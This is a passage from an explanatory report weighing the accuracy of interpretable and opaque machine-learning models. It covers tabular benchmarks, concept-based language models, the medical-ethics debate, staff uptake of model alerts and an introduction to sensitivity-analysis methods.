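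| Random forest | opaque | 0.8407 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | opaque | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | opaque | 0.8439 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | opaque | 0.8395 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | opaque | 0.8440 |

The explainable boosting machine stayed within the preset margin of 0.005 against all nine other models. TabPFN v2 did slightly worse, which Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute to giving it the training data in samples of 10,000 people. TabICL, which had the best score, took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

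This is strong evidence, but only for one dataset. The models estimated whether people had already had a heart attack, not whether they would have one. The survey answers may not contain enough information for a better model to use, since such different methods all scored near 0.84.

Recidivism prediction has produced a similar result. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), tested it on records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right in about 65% of cases, while a linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right in about 67%.

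The researchers also trained a more flexible model of their own on seven inputs, and it did no better than COMPAS. This suggests that the small accuracy gap is not simply due to COMPAS being a poor opaque model. As the previous section explained, small gaps are expected when chance plays a large part in the outcome.

Researchers used two real public-policy problems to test the assumption that people understand interpretable models better. They measured how well people understood each model, for example by asking them to predict its output or name its most important input. They found no direct trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people understood it, but they also did not find that people understood the interpretable models better. One possible reason is that more information about a model confused people. A developer who gives up accuracy to make a model easier to understand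 should therefore check that its intended users understand it.

### Tables where the gap is large

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 datasets by researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp. According to the article, a more explainable model could be used on almost 70% of them without losing accuracy. But in the published study, the best opaque model beat the best interpretable one on 69% of the 90 datasets, so the article seems to have reversed the figure.

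The study still supports a weaker version of the article's advice. The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and on a few others the interpretable model was clearly better. The gap tended to be larger where a straight line could not separate the two outcomes, and smaller where more of the input information was irrelevant.

The researchers limited their interpretable models to seven leaves, rules or weights and did not test GAMs. They left out boosted trees, which are among the strongest opaque models for tabular data. Their 69% therefore comes from comparing very small models with opaque models that were not the best available. They also chose the best model of each type by its score on the test data, which makes the reported scores somewhat too high.

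*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports results for individual datasets. This table shows macro F1, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct and weights every class equally. The last column is the difference between XGBoost and the better of the two interpretable models.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
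| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Adult | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spambase | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Covertype | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

The gaps are small on the credit and customer-churn datasets, which concern decisions that people make. They are largest for recognising gesture phases from body movements and forest types from terrain. In those two tasks, the inputs probably determine most of the answer, but only in complicated combinations. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise predicts that additive models will lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, but remain competitive on small tables. These gaps might be smaller against a GAM with pair terms, which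 the comparison did not include.

Elhadri and colleagues propose a method, XNNTab, to close the gap. It trains a neural network, separates what the network has learned into simpler features, and describes the features with short rules. XNNTab scored 0.634 on the gesture data, almost matching XGBoost, but fell well behind it on the forest data, with 0.878. A person could read any single rule but would struggle to follow the average forest prediction, which used 115 active features. XNNTab also adds the rules after training and cannot always find one for a feature.

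### Choosing which interpretable model to enter

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real datasets. It includes no opaque model, so it cannot show how much less accurate interpretable models are. Its results help in choosing which interpretable model to compare with an opaque one.

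Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities. Explainable boosting machines also had a slight lead on yes-or-no outcomes, but the other methods' results overlapped so much that the properties of a dataset did not predict which method would do best. A developer with a yes-or-no problem therefore has to try several methods. The optimal trees described in the previous section were much smaller than ordinary decision trees of limited depth, but slightly less accurate.

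Billa and colleagues also tested the methods under distribution shift by changing the mix of outcomes in the test data. When the task was to predict quantities, the leading methods kept their ranks, while decision trees and polynomial formulas fell. A developer who expects conditions to change may want to run this test on the opaque model too.

The study also contains a warning about uneven tuning. An earlier paper introducing a rival type of GAM found that the new model could outperform explainable boosting machines, but Billa and colleagues usually found the reverse. They say the results differ because the earlier paper switched off the explainable boosting machine's pair terms.

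### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence for a gap on tabular data comes from public benchmarks where developers can submit their best methods. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system. Each dataset counts as a match between two methods, and the one with the lower error wins. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of matches, and the benchmark fixes a default random forest's rating at 1,000.

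| Method in TabArena, 2025 | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 1,414 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned, several combined | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1,236 | 15.0% |
| Explainable boosting machine, default settings | 1,202 | 16.0% |

The first three rows also show tuned methods with several versions combined. On these ratings, LightGBM would beat the best explainable boosting machine on about four datasets in five. Combining several explainable boosting machines makes the result harder to read, so the single tuned version is the fairer interpretable candidate. Its rating is lower still. But even the default explainable boosting machine would beat a default random forest on about three datasets in four. Breiman had used the random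 forest as his example of accuracy that a readable model could not reach.

Elo reflects how often a method wins, but not by how much. Improvability measures the percentage by which a method's error would fall if it matched the best method on each dataset. For a model that gets 10% of cases wrong, an improvability of 14.4% would mean that the best method gets about 8.6% wrong. Whether 1.4 fewer errors per hundred cases matters depends on the use, but the gap looks much smaller than losing four matches in five.

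Opaque models have since improved. *TabAbax* (2026) reports TabArena ratings from October 2026 of 1,781 for the foundation model TabFM and 1,410 for tuned LightGBM. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1,866 for its own foundation model. LightGBM's rating has fallen since 2025 because its competition has become stronger, not because its predictions have worsened. An explainable boosting machine that already trailed LightGBM is probably further behind the leaders now.

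The lead also depends on the benchmark. *TabAbax* includes results from BeyondArena, a broader collection that has 142 datasets to TabArena's 51. By the Elo formula, TabFM's expected share of wins over LightGBM falls from 89% on TabArena to 67% on BeyondArena. For Causilo, another foundation model, it falls from 89% to 74%.

Foundation models have a moderate accuracy advantage over boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025), a report on software for running foundation models, puts the advantage at 2 to 4 percentage points, with mean accuracies of about 85–88% for foundation models and 83–86% for boosted trees. These figures come from people who develop tools for foundation models. Both methods are also opaque, so the gap to an interpretable model could be larger or smaller.

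Most of these benchmarks do not closely resemble deployment. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest foundation models win about 83% of comparisons on the TabBench V2 benchmark. Every dataset in that benchmark rests on the assumption that test and training cases come from the same source, so the result does not show how the models perform under distribution shift.

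Noise may be another weakness. The developers of TabAbax train it on artificial tables, leaving out those whose outcome is too hard to predict. They acknowledge that this may make the model worse on real data with a weak signal, which they say is common. The heart survey seems to be such a case, and two older foundation models had no useful advantage on it.

### Images and language

Making an image or language network interpretable usually requires changing how it works. In one approach, the concept bottleneck, the network first estimates features that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then bases its answer only on those. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) found no loss of accuracy when such a network graded arthritis in knee X-rays. When it identified bird species, the error rate rose from about 18% to between 20% and 24%, depending on the training method.

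The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* makes the stronger claim that several image network designs it cites gain a great deal of interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. But a person can follow only the last step of their computation, as with the bird-recognition networks in the previous section.

Researchers at OpenAI tried to simplify the internal calculation of language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with nearly all the connections set to zero, so that each unit depends on only a few others. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code, they could isolate the few units involved and trace the steps. The isolated parts were about 16 times smaller than those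 in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

Gao and colleagues estimated that these interpretable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. A developer with a fixed amount of computing would therefore have to accept a far weaker model. The team could also explain only narrow tasks this way, and could not extend the method to large models.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller accuracy gap for a different design. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which built a language model called Steerling-8B. They first labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text with a library of over 33,000 concepts. They then added a layer just before the model's output that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts. Users can see which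 concepts made a word more likely, and can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output.

To measure the layer's effect on performance, the team trained models with and without it across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing. The layer made the models slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. This is the most relevant evidence because the models are otherwise similar. The team also reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. That figure combines the effect of interpretability with the effect of less training.

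The results come from the model's developer, Guide Labs, and the strongest commercial models are much larger than Steerling-8B. The design also leaves much of the model opaque. Part of each prediction can pass through features that have no label. The network that turns a text into concepts is an ordinary transformer, so a person can read how the concepts add up to a prediction but cannot follow how the model arrived at them. Guide Labs gave up far less accuracy than Gao and colleagues did, but its model is also less interpretable.

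### Why the two sides cite different data

Advocates of interpretable models mostly draw on tables about people and equipment, such as Rudin's examples of arrests, sleep apnoea and manhole explosions. Each column in such tables already means something, and experts have often chosen the columns because they matter. Much of the outcome also depends on unrecorded events. *Interpretable Machine Learning* says that most methods predict about equally well on such data.

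People who expect a large gap tend to think of images, sound and text. LeCun, who argued at Long Beach that interpretability is unnecessary, is best known for neural networks that recognise images. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, and the same cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a sum of one curve per pixel cannot recognise it. A model that recognises the cat has to build its own features from combinations of thousands of inputs. INSEAD Knowledge recommends trying simple models first, but accepts that an opaque model may be the only feasible choice for face recognition or text generation.

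The two sides can also disagree about the same table because they measure the gap differently. In the heart survey, CatBoost's AUC was 0.0009 higher than the explainable boosting machine's. A leaderboard that counts wins would give one to the opaque model, but a hospital that had set a margin of 0.005 would treat the two as equivalent. Someone choosing between models needs to know the size of the difference, in units such as patients missed or loans unpaid, measured on cases like those the model will be used on.

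## Weighing accuracy against the reasons for wanting to understand

In the previous section's hypothetical hospital, the opaque model caught 85% of the patients who deteriorated and the interpretable one caught 82%. The test was too small to confirm the difference, but suppose a larger one does. The hospital then has to decide whether understanding the model is worth missing three more of every hundred patients who deteriorate.

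### The surgeon who can explain and the machine that cannot

Supporters of accuracy often illustrate the choice with a thought experiment about surgery. In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, sponsored the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Business Reporter's *When it comes to AI, it turns out things really are either black or white* describes asking an audience from finance, robotics and machine learning to imagine needing an operation for cancer. A human surgeon could explain every part of the procedure but had a 15% chance of killing the patient. A robotic arm had a 2% chance of failure but could not answer questions. All but one of the audience chose the robot.

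Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posed a similar question on Twitter on 20 February 2020. He imagined a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate, and asked whether people wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. Hinton thinks people can be opaque too. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he points out that they recognise a handwritten number without being able to explain how.

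The 2018 vote suggests that people will give up an explanation to avoid a large risk of dying. As Hinton's question implies, this is a good argument against banning opaque systems outright. It is less helpful to the hospital, which is choosing between two models only three points apart.

The success rates in the thought experiment are also given as facts, but a real patient has only estimates. Epic's sepsis model did much worse in outside testing than the company had reported, so a patient who heard the 2% figure from the robot's manufacturer would have reason to doubt it.

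Even a correct average may not apply to a particular patient. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied to Hinton by asking about the 10% whom the machine fails to cure. If its training data contained too many white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black patients. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on this exchange, adds that the best choice depends on whether the two surgeons fail on the same patients. Suppose the machine cures 95% of typical tumours and 70% of unusual ones, and one tumour in five is unusual. Its average cure rate is then 90%. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both kinds, sending the unusual tumours to the human raises the overall rate to 92%. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox") also says that the preference depends on the complexity of the cancer and on how typical the patient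 is.

Crawford's objection is a strong argument against relying on averages, but it does not show that the model has to be interpretable. The hospital can find the group of patients for whom the model does badly by recording results separately for different kinds of patient, without knowing how the model works internally.

The audience in 2018 also had no third option, such as a robot that was both precise and understandable, as Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin objected in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). The competition's rules required entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but one team submitted a fully interpretable model instead. The criticism is fair when someone assumes a trade-off without looking for a good interpretable model. It applies less to the hospital, which has already built one and found it slightly worse.

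### The case for accuracy

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for favouring accuracy in medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard set out his reasoning in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* before disputing it. Like LeCun in the 2017 debate, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin long before they understood it. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. If patients accept such drugs because they work, London argues, they can accept an opaque model for the same reason. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is solid assurance that some other benefit outweighs the risk.

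Convincing explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

Readable models can create a similar false confidence. Suppose staff can see how much weight a model gives a negative cocaine test in predicting that a patient will soon return to hospital. They may be tempted to act on that weight, even though the test result does not cause the return and knowing its weight does not tell them how to prevent it.

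The comparison has the same weak point as LeCun's, since most models have never been tested in a clinical trial. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote the philosopher Thomas Grote, who warns that better health for patients cannot be inferred from better diagnostic accuracy. A model's accuracy can also change when the patients or the record-keeping change, whereas a tablet has the same composition in every hospital.

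When doctors don't know how a drug works, they cannot easily predict how it will interact with other drugs. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls such gaps in understanding "intellectual debt". *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) applies his idea to a hospital where one opaque system diagnoses patients and another decides who gets a scarce treatment. Both systems may have passed their own tests without anyone having tested them together.

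The drug comparison therefore gives much stronger support to an opaque model that has improved results in a trial than to one that only has a good AUC. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes a similar position, that opacity is acceptable once researchers have established that the intervention is reliable and benefits patients.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend opaque models with a more general theory of when a belief is justified, called computational reliabilism. Hatherley (2025) explains in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that, under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the model is reliable, even if the doctor cannot follow its reasoning. The evidence for reliability includes the quality of the design and testing, the use of established scientific knowledge, and acceptance by the relevant communities. If the doctor and the model disagree,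 the doctor should go with whichever is more reliable.

Hatherley objects that it is often unclear whether the doctor or the model is more accurate. A model may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse in one town or for one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. This is a serious problem for a doctor deciding whether to defer to a model, but less serious for a hospital choosing between two models, because the hospital can test both on the same patients and compare them group by group.

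Another philosopher, Maya Krishnan, doubted in 2020 that interpretability serves the purposes people claim for it. She argued that the concept is unclear and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. In her view, they should pursue that aim directly, and the best method may not involve interpreting the model. For example, a hospital worried about discrimination can compare the model's recall for men and women.

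Her argument works well for aims that someone can measure from the model's outputs, but less well when a person wants the reason itself, such as a rejected applicant who wants to dispute the grounds for the refusal. Hatherley credits Krishnan with identifying a problem between these cases, in which a doctor disagrees with an opaque model and does not know how much to change their own opinion. The model's past accuracy helps, but the doctor cannot check whether the model has overlooked something about this patient.

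### The case for the interpretable model

Rudin argues that people making serious decisions often have information that the model does not use. COMPAS, a risk tool used in courts whose workings are secret, does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges have to combine that information with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. They would see the omission immediately if the model were transparent.

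The company could solve part of this problem by publishing a list of inputs while keeping the formula secret. The list would not show the judge how much each input contributed to the score, which matters when one of them is misleading. Suppose a nurse knows that a patient's pulse is high only because he has just climbed the stairs. With an additive model, she can see how much the pulse added to the estimated risk and subtract it. With an opaque model, she could enter a normal pulse and run the model again, if the software allowed it. Varying the input would then give her much of the help she wanted from reading the model.

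Rudin also points out that complicated models leave more room for human error. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. If people enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

With seven entries it is about 7%. Such errors have affected bail decisions, according to Rudin, and they can make a model less accurate in use than in testing. But the problem comes from the number of facts people type in, so an opaque model with seven inputs would avoid most of it. An opaque model that takes its inputs directly from electronic records might too, though the records can also contain errors.

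A common compromise is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin rejects this because an explanation that always matched the model could replace the model, while one that matched it in 90% of cases would be wrong in the other 10%, and the user could not tell which cases those were. Even an explanation that predicts the model's output perfectly can give the wrong reasons. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the American data Rudin has studied, so an explanation could attribute a high score to race even though the model never used race.

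Some explanations are also too incomplete to help. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same dog picture, marking the parts that influenced an image network. The maps look almost the same, even though one shows the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a flute. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard similarly argue that a doctor who disagrees with a model's high-risk result on a breast scan learns little from seeing which areas the model relied on.

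These are good reasons not to treat a post-hoc explanation as equivalent to an interpretable model, but such explanations can still be useful. Rudin suggests calling many of them summaries of the model's predictions, since they can show how the predictions tend to vary with the inputs. HealthExec reports that a group led by Boris Babic of the University of Toronto warned in *Science* in 2021 that people overstate the benefits of requiring black-box algorithms to be explainable and underestimate the drawbacks.

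In IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin says she would like a system that allows a black box in a high-stakes decision only if no interpretable model is equally accurate. She had not yet come across a serious application that needed a black box. But if the hospital's three-point gap is real and nobody can close it with an interpretable model, her rule does not prohibit the more accurate model.

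Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard go further and argue that the less accurate model can sometimes be the better choice. A prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Doctors may ignore a system they do not understand, even if it performs well, and the hospital then loses the benefit of its accuracy. Psychologists call the tendency to reject a good algorithm "algorithm aversion". It is most common among experts, people who have seen the system make a mistake, and people who find the system opaque.

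Doctors may also have good reasons to care less about accuracy. The same paper cites interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. For them, knowing why the system picked an area could matter more than a slightly better score. One could reply that the hospital should train its staff to use the more accurate model instead of giving in to their preferences. Whether training works is a practical question, and the hospital can calculate how large a difference in use between the two models it could tolerate.

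### When higher uptake outweighs higher accuracy

Let uptake be the share of a model's correct alerts on which staff act. The number of patients helped is then the number who deteriorate, multiplied by recall and by uptake. If uptake is 90% for the opaque model and 95% for the interpretable one, the figures per 1,000 deteriorating patients are:

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
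| Patients the model catches | 850 | 820 |
| Uptake | 90% | 95% |
| Patients helped | 765 | 779 |

The less accurate model helps 14 more patients. To find the break-even point, write u for the opaque model's uptake and v for the interpretable model's, and set the two results equal:

850 × u = 820 × v

u / v = 820 / 850 ≈ 0.965

The opaque model therefore helps more patients unless its uptake is below about 96.5% of the other model's. If staff act on 95% of the interpretable model's correct alerts, they must act on about 91.6% of the opaque model's for it to help as many patients. A larger accuracy gap takes a larger difference in uptake to cancel. With a gap of eight points, the top of the range in the previous section's first test, the break-even ratio falls to about 91%.

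Counting false alarms changes the result a little. In the previous section's example, for every 1,000 deteriorating patients, the opaque model would raise about 1,150 false alarms and the interpretable one about 1,180, and nine false alarms cancelled out one catch. If staff act on false alarms as often as on correct alerts, the interpretable model's lead shrinks from 14 patients to about 4, and the break-even ratio falls to about 95.4%. But if reading the model helps staff recognise mistakes, so that they act on only 80% of its false alarms, the lead grows to about 24 patients.

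The calculation treats every correct alert as equally useful, but the patients whom only the opaque model catches may be the ones who look well. Staff might be especially likely to dismiss those alerts, or they might gain the most from them because they would not have noticed the danger themselves.

The uptake figures here are invented. The interpretable model has an advantage only if staff follow its correct alerts more often, or reject more of its mistakes, than they would with the opaque model.

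### Do people use a model better when they can read it?

Mayo Clinic Platform's *We Need to Open Up the AI Black Box* cites a survey in which 88% of New Zealand physicians said they were more likely to trust an algorithm that gave an understandable explanation. Nussberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which people avoided relying on a joke-recommending system that seemed opaque to them, even though they knew it did better than humans. But people choosing jokes have little to lose by ignoring good advice, and what doctors say in a survey may differ from what they do.

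In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested behaviour directly in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and for each version some participants could see the weights while others saw only the prediction. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

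In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could read the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so by that measure they understood it better. Yet their final estimates followed their model no more closely than the estimates of people who had the eight-input model as a black box, even though they said they were slightly more confident in the model. On average, they would have done better by copying the model's answer.

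The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could read the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices had the same result.

In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst, both at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments. The later experiments suggest that the extra information overloaded people. In the third, participants estimated each price before seeing the model, and those given the readable model then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, when the researchers gave some participants a note pointing out that certain apartments were unusual,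 the disadvantage of the readable model almost disappeared.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that people will use a readable model better, but weaker evidence about hospitals. The participants were members of the public who received a fixed payment and weren't responsible for patients, while nurses might learn over months when a model tends to fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also designed the first experiment to detect an average difference of at least $50,000 in how closely people followed the model. It could have missed a smaller effect, and in the hospital a 3.5% difference in uptake is enough to change the choice of model.

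The 2026 review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* concludes that explanations may increase clinicians' trust, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on how people present and interpret them. This conclusion is about explanations of a model's output, so it applies only indirectly to models that clinicians can read for themselves.

The hospital could measure uptake by giving each model to different wards and recording which correct alerts staff act on. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an uptake of 95% from one of 91.6%, it would need nearly 900 correct alerts from each model. At the rates in the example, that means more than 10,000 patients per model, and more still if staff habits differ between wards. A smaller trial could at least show whether staff ignore one of the models altogether. The hospital could also use it to test simple improvements, such as asking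 nurses for their own judgement before they see the alert, which the third apartment experiment suggests might help them notice mistakes.

### When the model changes

Uptake may also change over time. Developers retrain models because patients, treatments and record-keeping change, and Hatherley argues that each update can create a new kind of opacity. He imagines a doctor who enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, because adding training data can reduce a model's accuracy, and the doctor cannot see why it changed. Two hospitals that have each retrained the model on local data can also get different diagnoses from identical details.

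People learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which the joint accuracy of people and models fell sharply after an update, then recovered as the users adjusted. Suppose the hospital's staff normally act on 95% of either model's correct alerts, but their uptake of the opaque model's alerts falls to 80% after each update. If these periods of lower uptake total more than about twelve weeks a year, the opaque model's average uptake drops below 96.5% of the interpretable model's, and its advantage in accuracy disappears.

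That example optimistically assumes that uptake won't fall when the interpretable model changes. Its users also form habits, and few will study a new set of curves. But an interpretable model makes it possible to find out what changed. A doctor who serves as the hospital's expert can compare the old and new curves for age or blood pressure and warn colleagues about the difference.

For an opaque model, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same past patients and examine the cases where their answers differ. It can also update less often, at the risk of using an outdated model. Hatherley discusses other remedies, including explanations that compare the two versions and updates designed to stay compatible with what users expect, but thinks each has significant limitations or risks.

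### What the public prefers

The people affected by a decision may not want the same things as the people using the model. Nussberger and colleagues asked 2,475 people in seven studies how they felt about interpretability in AI. In representative samples from the United States and Britain, they rated its importance at about 3.7 out of 5 on average. They rated it higher when the stakes were high or when the system distributed something scarce, such as vaccines. In the first study, with 170 American participants, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs.

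In another study, participants rated interpretability as important whether a system was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, though slightly less so for the more accurate systems. But when they had to trade one quality for the other, they leaned towards accuracy. This preference was stronger when the stakes were high, even though that was also when they had rated interpretability as most important.

This preference was weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants set a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, on the accuracy side. Higher stakes had a very small effect. Nobody would want a system that is completely explainable and never right, so the answers are weak evidence of how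 people would choose between models with 85% and 82% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members, that spent five days discussing systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. In the two healthcare scenarios, the jurors favoured accuracy, partly because of the consequences for individuals and society. In the two scenarios outside healthcare, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but they had much more time to consider the question than people answering an online survey.

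The jurors said they wanted explanations partly so that people could learn from them and improve their prospects. A refused borrower who knows that late payments lowered the score can start paying on time, but a deteriorating patient gains little from knowing which measurement set off the alert. A lender may therefore have reason to give up more accuracy for an interpretable model than a hospital would.

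## Carrying out a sensitivity analysis

If two candidates remain after a hospital or lender has weighed accuracy against understanding, it can learn more about both by varying their inputs. The work has six steps:

1. State the question.
2. Choose which inputs to vary, and a realistic range for each.
3. Choose a method.
4. Run the model on the cases that the method requires.
5. Check that more runs would give about the same result.
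6. Compare the result with what people who know the field expect.

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs and assumptions that matter most, from uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain a prediction is.

### Choosing the question and the ranges

The choice of method depends on the question. The position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists several uses, such as finding inputs that make no difference, deciding which new data would reduce uncertainty most, and testing how far a decision depends on an assumption. A hospital might want to know which of 20 inputs its nurses could stop entering. It would need a method that can show an input has almost no effect anywhere, which is harder than finding the most important input.

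The hospital might instead ask what pushes patients over the alert threshold. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this called Monte Carlo filtering. The analyst runs the model on many random cases, separates those that raise an alert from the rest, and looks for inputs whose values differ between the two groups.

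The ranges also depend on the question. To learn which inputs account for the differences between patients, the hospital should vary each one over the spread in its own records. It should vary temperature only by the thermometer's likely error if it wants to learn whether a faulty thermometer could change an alert. Temperature could matter a lot in one analysis and little in the other, and both results would be correct.

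### One input at a time

The simplest method starts from a typical case, changes one input, keeps the others fixed and records the new output. It takes few runs and anyone can understand the result. It works well for a model that only adds up separate effects, because each input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. It can fail badly when inputs interact, as this formula shows:

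f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₂x₃

The three inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The analyst starts with all three at 0 and varies one at a time. Moving x₁ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 4, and moving x₂ the same way raises it by 2. Moving x₃ has no effect, because the formula multiplies it by x₂, which is 0. The analyst would wrongly conclude that x₃ is irrelevant, when moving it from −1 to 1 would raise the output by 6 if x₂ were 1.

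*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric argument against changing one input at a time, which it calls the most popular method in the literature. If every input runs from −1 to 1, the possible cases fill a cube. Changing one input from the centre moves a case at most 1 away, so every case tested lies inside a ball that just touches the cube's faces. The ball fills 52% of the cube with three inputs but only 0.25% with ten, so with ten inputs nearly all the possible combinations lie outside it.

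### Derivatives and Morris screening

A derivative is the slope of the output as one input changes by a tiny amount. At the centre, the slopes for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 1 and 0, so a derivative at a single point misses the effect of x₃ too. Calculating the slopes at many points across the whole range and averaging their squares solves this problem. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling out. The averages for the formula are 4, 4 and 3, which show that x₃ matters.

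This works for smooth models, including many neural networks, but not for decision trees or boosted trees. Their output changes in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, even if the next step is large.

The Morris method uses larger changes and so avoids this problem. For each input it calculates an "elementary effect":

EEᵢ = [f(x with xᵢ raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

The analyst runs the model on a random starting case, then raises one input by Δ and runs it again. The analyst keeps that change and moves the next input, running the model after each move, until every input has moved once. With d inputs, one such path takes d + 1 runs and gives one effect per input. Ten paths through a model with 20 inputs take 210 runs.

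The analyst then calculates three figures for each input. The first is the mean effect, μ, which can be misleading because opposite effects cancel out. For x₃ the effect is 3x₂, which is negative as often as it is positive, so μ is 0. The second, μ*, is the mean size of the effect, ignoring its sign, and is 1.5 for x₃. The third is the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the effect varies from point to point. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) explains that a high μ* means a strong influence, and a high σ means that the input interacts with others or has a curved effect. The method cannot distinguish between these two causes of a high σ.

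### Sobol indices

A Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that comes from one input, alone or together with others. If the inputs are independent, an analyst can write any model as a constant plus one term per input, one term per pair of inputs, and so on up to a term involving all of them. The variances of these terms add up to the variance of the output, so each term has a definite share.

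The first-order index measures what an input does alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

The analyst fixes the input xᵢ at one value, averages the output over all values of the other inputs, repeats this for other values of xᵢ, and measures how much the average varies.

The total index adds everything the input does in combination with others:

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

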